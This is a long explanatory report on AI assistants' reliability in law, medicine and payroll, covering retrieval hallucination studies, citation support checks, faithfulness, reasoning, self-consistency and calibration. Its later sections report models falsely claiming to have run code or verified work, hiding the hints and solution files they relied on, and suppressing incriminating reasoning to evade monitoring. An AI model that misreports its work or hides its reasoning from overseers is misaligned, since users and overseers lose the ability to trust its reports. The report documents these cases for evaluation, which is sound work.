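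The researchers coded the responses by hand, first marking each one as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then marked correct responses as grounded if the citations supported the key claims, misgrounded if they did not, and ungrounded if there were no citations. A response counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, as accurate if it was correct and grounded, and as incomplete otherwise. The hallucination rate therefore includes some correct answers whose citations did not support the key claims. A separate coder who had only the written instructions agreed with the original label on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses.

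| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

LLRX reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Westlaw's tool, which appeared to run on GPT-4, hallucinated on 33%. This comparison is the study's closest measure of what retrieval adds to a given model, but it is rough because the model versions may have differed and the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless necessary.

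Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, had a low hallucination rate mainly because it gave few complete answers. Nearly half of those complete answers were hallucinated. Westlaw's responses were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a false claim.

These error rates are probably higher than those in everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. They don't present the results as an estimate for all legal queries. They were testing whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and 202 hard questions were enough for that.

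### Where the premises fail

The tools listed the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with each hallucinated response to look for likely causes. Three of the causes match premises in the argument above. Many responses had more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Likely cause | Premise that fails | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
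|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | Right document | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | In force and applicable | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | Answer follows | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a false premise | None | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A search that measures similarity can retrieve documents on the wrong legal issue. Lexis+ AI responded to a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, with a source on "moral turpitude", a similarly worded but unrelated term. When asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. An agent might do better by working out the legal issue before searching. Follow-up questions make the search harder because they often depend on earlier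 ones. In LexRAG, a 2025 test of multi-turn legal consultations that LLRX describes, the best recall (the share of relevant material found) was only 33%.

**Authority and date.** Cosine similarity does not measure legal force. The current and annulled salary rules deal with the same subject in similar language, so their vectors will be close together. A developer can label documents by date and status and filter out those no longer in force, but this works only if the labels are correct. A filter that treated the Code of Federal Regulations as current law would have admitted the annulled rule for eighteen months. According to the Federal Register website, legal researchers should check its pages, which include the correction notice, against an official edition because the web version is unofficial.

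A label on a whole document can also fail to show that part of it describes outdated law. Lexis+ AI cited a case that no court had overturned, but relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the text and left out any case flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard removed citations from the claims that users most needed to check.

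**Sufficiency.** Joren and colleagues call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, because a system has to judge sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer. The annulled overtime rule is therefore sufficient by their definition. They suggest that a system could use this judgment to decide whether to search again. That would help with many questions, but it would end the search too early on the overtime question.

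Retrieved passages often don't contain enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label passages as sufficient or insufficient, after finding that it matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. On a benchmark of questions that require several facts, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference.

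The tested models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined when the retrieved text was insufficient. Retrieval also made them decline less often overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer once it has the information. But the leading models still got 35 to 62% of questions right when the text was insufficient, by using what they had learned in training or by guessing. A user who sees a correct answer beside a list of sources could easily assume that the sources support it.

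In the overtime example, splitting documents into passages can separate rules that the model needs together. The $684 minimum is in section 541.600 of the regulations, while the limit on counting commissions is in section 541.602. A model that receives only the first could wrongly approve the exemption for the employee with a $30,000 salary and $10,000 in commissions. The May 2026 correction notice has a similar gap because it summarises the duties test in a sentence but replaces the unchanged paragraphs defining those duties with asterisks.

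Joren and colleagues reduced errors by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were likely to be wrong, and withholding those. The share of correct answers among the questions the models still answered rose by 2 to 10%. All these results come from 2024 models. Newer ones are probably better at declining to answer, but they would still need another way to detect that a sufficient passage is out of date.

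The models made basic mistakes even when the right text was available. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" standard still applied to abortion regulations and cited three articles, all of which discussed the standard's reversal. One had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, and in another answer presented a company's announcement as a court's ruling. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may also follow its training data over the retrieved text, especially if it has seen a general rule many times and the retrieved passage contains an exception. Joren and colleagues also found wrong answers when the text was sufficient, so better searching alone would not fix the problem.

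### Since 2024

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. The old error rates don't apply to these products. Both companies disputed the study, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found fewer hallucinations. A critic quoted by LLRX replies that the vendors have not published their data. In July 2025, the testing firm Vals found that legal tools and ChatGPT with web search were each around 80% accurate, though it used different questions from Magesh and colleagues.

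AI as Normal Technology argues that better models have not yet produced more reliable legal products, because firms still have to adapt how they work. That seems too strong as a claim about the models' answers, because factual recall has improved a lot since 2024. But court records show that serious errors still reach the courts. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI among the tools named in incidents up to December 2025. Clio cites a database with more than 1,700 court decisions involving hallucinated material by July 2026. Neither source can provide an error rate, because nobody counts the filings without errors.

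Clio, which sells a retrieval tool, argues that retrieval changes the main risk from invented authorities to real ones that the model misdescribes. A federal appeals court decision from April 2026, *United States v. Farris*, is consistent with this claim. A lawyer's staff had used CoCounsel to prepare a brief, apparently after August 2025. The court found that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments.

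## Citation

Looking up the case names would not have exposed the false quotations in *Farris*. How much a citation proves depends on how the assistant attached it and what someone has checked since, though readers easily take it for proof.

### How a citation gets into an answer

A model without retrieval generates references from what it learned in training. It can give a plausible author, journal and year for an article that does not exist.

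With retrieval, the software numbers the passages in the model's input and instructs the model to end each sentence with the number of the passage it relies on. The interface turns that number into a link. The link leads to a real document because the software supplied that document, but the model predicted the number like any other token.

In other systems, the model drafts an answer without citations, and software then searches for a matching passage to cite for each sentence. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a variant that uses signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns, to trace sources, but this requires a second round of computing.

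Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On FEVER, a set of factual claims, citing while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but included only 27% of the expected sources. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and included 74% of the expected sources. On a test of open-ended questions, citing afterwards did better on both measures. Saxena and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes work, where broad coverage gives readers more to check. But a source found afterwards shows only that some document agrees with the sentence, not where the sentence came from.

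### Checkable and verified

An answer is checkable if someone could test its claims with reasonable effort, and verified only once someone has done so. People who treat a cited answer as verified assume that errors would come to light because anyone can open the links and compare each claim with its source. But an error will be caught in time only if a person or program opens the links before the user acts.

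Checking an answer against its citations often takes longer than it looks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, contain 13 claims on average and cite a median of eight pages. At two minutes a claim, a reader would need 26 minutes to check an average summary. A 2025 Pew Research Center analysis of the recorded web browsing of about 900 US adults, cited in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found that they rarely opened the sources behind the summaries.

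Even careful readers may check which sources an answer cites without checking whether those sources support it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors described feeling more secure after looking at an assistant's references. One used the search assistant Perplexity because it shows its sources. A doctor can learn something about a source's reliability from its name, but not whether it supports the sentence beside it.

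A citation is still useful because it saves the reader from having to find the source. A payroll specialist who receives "$684 a week" with a link to section 541.600 can compare the two in a minute.

### Four questions

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. In a regulated field, adequacy includes whether the source has authority and is still in force. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth question, whether the answer was actually based on the source.

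Software can check whether a cited source exists, even in work that people have put their names to. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found 4,046 fabricated references, or about one in every 24,000 references. The rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023.

However, a citation can pass an existence check and still not support the claim. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with citations, apparently from memory. When they told the models to cite articles by their index number in PubMed, the US database of biomedical research, every number led to a real article. But an automatic checker found that the article didn't support the claim in 96% of cases for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. For example, the number cited for a claim about emollients led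 to an article on laparoscopic imaging. PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so a made-up number of the right length will usually match a real article.

### Does the source support the claim?

A support check tests whether a passage entails a claim. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a program that runs these checks on a large scale. The researchers described a preliminary version in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). The program generates medical questions from reference texts, collects each model's response and sources, splits the response into statements, and has a model judge whether the sources support them. A statement passes if any source in the same response supports it, which is a lenient standard.

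The published study covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. These figures imply that unsupported statements cluster in the same responses. If they occurred independently, a response with five statements would be fully supported 17% of the time, but just over half of the responses were fully supported. A reader who finds one unsupported statement should therefore trust the rest of that response less.

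Some of the errors could have hurt someone. In the preliminary version, GPT-4 with retrieval recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, in which current flows one way, but cited a source that discussed only biphasic ones. Support was weakest for questions from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice, with only 30% of responses fully supported.

These figures come from a model used as a judge, so they depend on how well it judges. In the preliminary version, the judge agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Stanford HAI, the doctors agreed with one another less often than that. Doctors' independent assessments also supported the published results. However, an unsupported statement may still be true, and the study did not measure how many unsupported statements were false.

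### Where support stands in 2026

The models in SourceCheckup are now old. More recent studies give very different figures, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Claims or statements without full support |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search, published April 2025 | About 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | Google summaries, trending searches, March–April 2026 | 11% |
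| Agnoli and colleagues | Google summaries, health questions, September 2026 | 43% of cited statements |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quotations by GPT-5.4, published 2026 | 24% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quotations by Claude Opus 5, published 2026 | 63% |

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and received 7,583 summaries. A model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split them into single claims and compared 98,020 of these with the text of the pages each summary cited. About 7% of the claims did not appear on any cited page, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted on 1.4%. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

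The true rate may be lower than 11%, because the researchers did not collect social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Weather searches also inflated the measured rate. Forecast pages changed after Google wrote a summary and before the researchers saved the page, so an accurate claim could look unsupported. An overtime answer from April 2026 would have the same problem if someone checked it against the regulation as republished in May. A checker therefore needs a dated copy of the source as well as a link.

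Xu and colleagues found that only 5% of claims in answers to health searches were unsupported. Five months later, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, to the same Google feature. They estimate that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. One answer to a parent included an instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

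The difference is too large for the margin of error to explain. The 5% comes from just 74 summaries of trending searches, while the HealthBench questions were longer and more clinical. The second study also appears to have checked whole sentences, so one unsupported detail could make a sentence fail. Its checker was stricter than human coders, although the estimate corrects for that. For someone with a complicated medical question, the higher figure is probably the better guide.

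Agnoli and colleagues also graded the summaries against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete (the correlation was 0.01), and those without citations scored about as well as the rest. Errors by the automatic checker could hide a weak relationship, and a weak relationship did appear among the shorter questions. Even so, a reader couldn't have used good citations as a sign of a good answer. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost, and checking the existing citations would not reveal what was missing.

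Exact quotations make support easier to check because the reader doesn't have to search a long page. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and to back every claim with words copied from the text. Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. Most of the shortfall came from quotations that supported only part of a claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%, so most of its claims did follow from the guidelines, but it had quoted too little to show this.

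In the overtime example, a model might write that a manager on a fixed salary of $769 a week meets both federal salary tests, and quote the sentence that sets the $684 minimum. A program can instantly confirm that the quotation is exact, but someone still has to notice that it doesn't cover the salary basis test.

### Small models as support checkers

Checking every claim with a leading model is expensive, so Jin and colleagues built Med-V1, a pair of models with three billion parameters each that can run on modest hardware. They trained the models on 1.5 million examples, each consisting of a claim, an article's title and abstract, a verdict and an explanation. A panel of larger models supplied the verdicts, on a scale from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement).

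On five biomedical test sets, the two versions of Med-V1 averaged 73% accuracy in sorting claims into supported, contradicted and undecided. Much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 72 and 74%, and the small models scored about 51% before training. When two annotators reviewed 200 of Med-V1's apparent errors, they attributed about 70% to debatable labels or badly written claims. If that share held for all the apparent errors, the real error rate would be 8 or 9%. But nobody reviewed the cases in which Med-V1 agreed with the label, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

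Jin and colleagues then ran one version on about 57,000 citations in clinical practice guidelines. It flagged roughly 2,700 in which the cited article seemed to contradict the guideline. Annotators examined 100 of the flags and confirmed 32. In one confirmed case, a guideline stated that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit.

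Two in three flags were unconfirmed, so Med-V1 can't replace a reviewer, but reviewing 2,700 citations is far less work than reviewing 57,000. The audit gives no false pass rate because nobody sampled the citations that Med-V1 left unflagged. Med-V1 receives only titles and abstracts and does not assess the quality of the evidence, so it could give a +2 to a claim that follows from a badly designed study.

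### Does the source have authority, and is it in force?

Suppose an employer asks in December 2026 whether a $40,000 salary is high enough for the overtime exemption. Each answer below gives a figure and cites a real document that supports it.

| Employer's location | Answer | Cited source | Authority and force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | No, the minimum is $1,128 a week | The 2024 federal rule | A court annulled it | Wrong |
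| Texas | Yes, the minimum is $684 a week | A law firm's newsletter | Not binding, but accurate | Right |
| Los Angeles | Yes, the minimum is $684 a week | The current federal regulation | Binding and in force | Wrong |

The figure in the first answer would pass a support check. Reading the rule more closely would not help, because a document can't include later court rulings on it. To find out whether a rule is in force, a checker has to consult later judgments and amendments, or an up-to-date list.

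The Los Angeles answer is harder to fault because nothing is wrong with the citation. But the citation doesn't support the "yes", which assumes that no other rule, such as California's, applies. Assistants usually attach citations to figures and rules, so a reader who checks only those will miss this assumption.

Ratings of source quality don't establish whether a source is authoritative either. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in Google's summaries were more credible on average than the full first page of search results, but slightly less credible than the top three. Agnoli and colleagues likewise found that the cited health pages scored a little below the top five results on four of six criteria. Pages score well on such ratings for features like a reputable publisher or a named author. An official page of the Code of Federal Regulations would surely have scored well in March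 2026, even though it still contained the annulled overtime rule.

### Did the answer rest on the source?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model had the document in its input, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. A model can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. For example, if it learned the $684 figure in training, it might write the figure from memory and then attach whichever retrieved passage agrees. The researchers call this post-rationalisation, and the resulting answer looks exactly like one that the model drew from the passage.

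To detect it, they tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model built for retrieval. They took short phrases from its cited answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other passages that gave no supporting facts, and asked the same questions again. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

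The 55% figure is misleading. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. Passages that the answer already cited elsewhere received a citation in every control run, so counting those citations can't measure the effect of the planted words. Relevant but uncited passages received no citations in the control, so the test remained sound for them. The model moved its citation to the planted words in 9 to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set of web questions. These rates may be lower because the model and choice of phrases differed, so they don't disprove the 57%.

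The planting test shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested memory directly by replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. A model that still gave the original fact must have remembered it. The smallest of six open models did this for 1.2% of claims and the worst for 15.7%, and the rate generally rose with size within one model family. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of these remembered claims.

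The rates depend on the size of the change. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the false value, gave the one it remembered, and objected that the source looked wrong. An assistant that did the same with the annulled overtime rule would have alerted the employer to the problem.

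Abbas and colleagues also found that standard support checkers did no better than chance at distinguishing remembered claims from those based on the passages. They argue that support checks are bound to fail here because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a fair point about ordinary answers, but the edited passages in the experiment no longer contained the remembered values, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result probably reflects weak checkers as well.

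Once someone has confirmed a claim against a source in force, the claim stands whether or not the model used that source. Whether the model uses the sources it cites, called faithfulness, matters for later answers. Suppose a model answers from memory that California's 2026 minimum salary for exempt employees is $70,304, and cites the state's official page. In December 2026 the figure is right and the page supports it, so the assistant passes every test its developer runs. On 1 January 2027 the minimum rises to $72,384. The developer can load the new page the same day, but a model that answers from memory may keep giving $70,304 with a link to it.

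## Extended reasoning, self-checking and confidence

If a model learned in training that California's 2026 minimum salary is $70,304 but is given a page that lists $72,384, it might detect the conflict by working through the question before answering. Developers now train their leading models to work this way. An assistant can also reread its draft, answer the same question several times, pass the draft to a second model, or state how confident it is. These methods have made assistants much better at problems with several steps, but a model must still search for any fact it hasn't learned or been given.

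### Working before answering

In extended reasoning, a model writes out its reasoning at length before giving an answer. It generates this reasoning one token at a time, like any other text, but each token becomes input for the next, so the model can split a problem into steps and use the result of each one. For the employee with a $30,000 salary and $10,000 in commissions, a model that answers "exempt" or "not exempt" at once can easily make the mistake of comparing $40,000 with $35,568. A model that reasons first can convert the salary to a weekly figure, add the commissions that the rule allows, and find that the total is less than $684.

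Developers teach this skill by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the methods that succeeded more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models trained this way learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. (A system card is a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a mathematics competition for US high school students, while o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74%. In regulated fields, reasoning should help most with misapplied rules and omissions. A model that lists the federal tests before applying them is less likely to omit the duties test, which was the error in the receptionist's case.

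### Rereading, repeating and asking another model

Software can have a model reread its work by returning the draft with an instruction to look for errors. Reasoning models often reread their work unprompted, before they finish an answer. Rereading can catch errors visible in the text, such as a division that gives $796 a week instead of $769, or an employee described as exempt in the first paragraph and owed overtime in the last.

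Another method, called self-consistency, is to run the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Slips tend to differ from run to run, so they lose the vote. Suppose a yes-or-no question has probability p of a right answer on each run. The probability that most of five runs are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each run has a 70% chance of being correct, a majority vote of five independent runs is correct 84% of the time. With a 40% chance per run, the vote is correct only 32% of the time, so voting makes a model that is usually wrong even less reliable. On a mathematics competition, OpenAI raised o1's score from 74% to 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers.

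A developer can also have a second model check the draft. Because the second model did not produce the original reasoning, it may detect a step that the first one skipped.

Users usually can't see whether any of these checks took place, and a model may report one that it never made. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an early version of the model that rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It then reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no means of running code. OpenAI tests for such false reports, including false reports of verification, on coding tasks chosen to provoke them. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, a log showing that a calculator ran, with its inputs and output, would be much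 better evidence of a check than a model's statement that "I have double-checked this".

### Why a long working-out looks like verification

An employer who watches an assistant work for several minutes may treat the result as verified because the reasoning is visible, the model has reviewed it, and asking again produces the same answer. These are better reasons for trust than citations, since some checking has taken place. But they hold only if the visible reasoning shows what produced the answer, rereading would expose a missing fact, and the answers agree because they are true.

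Chen, Benton and colleagues tested the first assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions, then asked each question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on the harder set of questions. Accounts that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is a poor sign that an account is faithful.

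In the overtime example, an employer might add, "My accountant says she's exempt." The assistant could then conclude that the employee is exempt because the accountant said so, but justify it with a page of analysis of her duties that never mentions the accountant.

The hint experiment probably exaggerates the problem for hard calculations. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it has to do part of a long calculation in its written steps. Both models are also old, but newer ones have similar gaps. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 coding tasks in which the files contained the solution, and the model used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic also translated an early version's internal activity into words. In some conversations, the translation suggested that the model had registered a caveat as important and then left it out of its response. In others,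 the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action it seemed to have already chosen. Anthropic looked mostly at conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, and the translations can be wrong, so these cases show what can happen but not how often.

Newer models' written reasoning is not clearly more faithful, either. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it may not apply to a payroll assistant, which would not normally be given that instruction.

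If a reader can check a step independently, it doesn't matter whether the model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached that step. For example, anyone can confirm that $40,000 divided by 52 is about $769. But a reader can't verify the step "the federal minimum is $1,128" from the stated reasoning alone.

### A ruling the model has never seen

A reasoning model whose training data end in October 2024 might be used without search in December 2026 to decide whether an employee earning $40,000 a year is exempt from overtime. Its training data include the 2024 overtime rule, which raises the minimum salary for exemption to $1,128 a week from January 2025. The model might reason that this date has passed and that $40,000 a year is about $769 a week, which is below the minimum, so the employee is not exempt. Rereading this reasoning would not reveal the error, because each step follows from the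 rule and the training data do not include the November 2024 judgment that vacated it.

A model can't work out by further reasoning how a court ruled after its training data ended. Suppose two worlds are identical until that point, and the court then annuls the rule in the first and upholds it in the second. The model has the same training and receives the same question in both, so it has the same probability, P, of answering that $40,000 reaches the minimum. That answer is right only in the first world, so the model's chance of being right is P there and 1 − P in the second. Further reasoning may change P, but it makes the same change in both worlds. A model that would be right 95% of the time if the court upheld the rule would be right 5% of the time if the court annulled it.

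An employer needs to know what the court decided. A model could try to predict the ruling, since a Texas court had struck down an earlier overtime rule, but even a good prediction is no substitute for the decision. Reasoning is more useful if it leads the model to notice that its information is two years old and that courts often hear challenges to such rules. The model can then search, or tell the employer what to look up. Current models have presumably learned about the Texas judgments, but some rule will change after each model's cut-off date. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, applied the overruled *Chevron* doctrine in the law school exam.

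o3 also showed that better reasoning need not mean fewer factual errors. In its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, while the older o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o3 attempted 92% of them and o1 only 63%. Of the extra 29 points, 12 were right and 17 were wrong.

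That result is old, but current figures still suggest that extra reasoning adds little to recall. Claude Fable 5.2 has several effort settings, which control how much it reasons. Artificial Analysis publishes the model's accuracy and net score (right minus wrong) on AA-Omniscience at the three highest settings. The other columns are calculated from those two figures.

| Effort setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
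|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Extra high | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% |

A model may need some reasoning to recall a half-remembered fact, so the difference between no reasoning and the "high" setting could be larger. Above "high", more reasoning seems to help the model recall little else.

### When answers agree

Repeating the question doesn't help with the missing judgment either. If the model with the 2024 training data answers "not exempt" on 95% of runs, a majority of five runs will give that wrong answer 99.9% of the time, and the employer will see near-perfect agreement. Agreement measures how likely the model is to give the same answer again. That is a fair guide to the truth in arithmetic, because mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers. It is a poor guide for a threshold that thousands of web pages once gave as $1,128, because the runs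 can all repeat that outdated figure.

A second model from the same family is a weak remedy, since it probably has similar training text and a similar cut-off date. Some of the leniency that Lu and colleagues found between related models could also be favouritism. Anthropic tests for this directly by having Claude grade records of bad behaviour that are labelled sometimes as Claude's and sometimes as those of another developer's model. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards records labelled as Claude's, but only by 0.1 points out of 10, so the label seems to matter very little. The test can't detect shared gaps in knowledge, though, because a grader that would itself give the minimum as $1,128 will approve that figure whatever the label.

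The same problem can affect the tests used to rate models. Szelestey and colleagues used GPT-5 to help write their questions on health, finance and law, included GPT-5 among the models they tested, and had GPT-5-mini judge the answers. They argue that using a different version as the judge lowers the risk of bias. Two other precautions probably lowered it more. People reviewed the questions against the sources, and the judge received the verified fact along with each answer, so it didn't have to rely on memory.

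### Calibration

An assistant that can't rule out errors can still estimate how likely they are. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 overtime questions and states a confidence each time. If it is calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right if calibrated | Right in fact |
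|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 540 | 480 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 180 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 45 |

This assistant is overconfident. It is right only 80% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, and 60% when it claims 70%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 percentage points.

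The confidence figure can come from the model's token probabilities, the share of repeated runs that agree, or a number the model gives when asked. Post-training can distort any of these. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of exam questions grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after post-training. That fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that developers' scoring methods reward confident guesses. The problem persisted in July 2026, when Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

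Good calibration would make abstention work better, since a developer could set the assistant to answer only when its confidence is above 90% and know roughly how many errors to expect. The user would still not know which answers are wrong. A perfectly calibrated assistant would get 60 of the 600 answers in the top row wrong. If 60 of those questions concerned rules that had changed since training, the assistant could get exactly those 60 wrong and still be perfectly calibrated. An assistant that is right 80% of the time could also be calibrated by attaching "80%" to every answer, but this would not help the user choose which answers to check.

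### Error rates in late 2026

General assistants have become much more reliable on questions of fact. The best net score on AA-Omniscience was 13 when the test appeared in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score on today's harder version is 67. Memorised questions don't seem to explain the rise. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on public questions than on those Artificial Analysis keeps private.

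In these tests, the questions are difficult and the model has no access to search. Error rates in ordinary use are lower. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, a second-hand account of an OpenAI system card, reports that 0.8% of the claims made by the earlier model GPT-5.2 Thinking were wrong, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. But 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, so an employer who took 0.8% as the risk of a bad answer would underestimate that risk about sevenfold. An AI model graded the responses, so both figures could be too low.

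OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of its earlier models had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was greatest at the lowest reasoning settings, which suggests that the accuracy gap between quick and slow answers is narrowing. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in normal use. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement somewhat, because the test is built from older models' mistakes and would miss new kinds of error.

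Published scores can also differ from what a user gets. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a note in OpenAI's announcement saying that each score was the maximum at any effort setting. Someone using a lower setting may see worse results. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

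A model that knows more still does not necessarily guess less. In June 2026, *Behold Mythos!* reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for recall but 15th for avoiding hallucination. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, leaving its net score about the same. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current test, at 8%. It can't know much, so it presumably declines most of the questions.

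If a payroll department asked 1,000 questions as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 would give about 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less, and its 4% hallucination rate implies at most 40 wrong answers. But its net score is no higher than 64, so it can't answer more than about 650 correctly. It would leave at least 330 questions unanswered or partly answered, and someone in the department would have to look those up.

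## Domain-bounded verification

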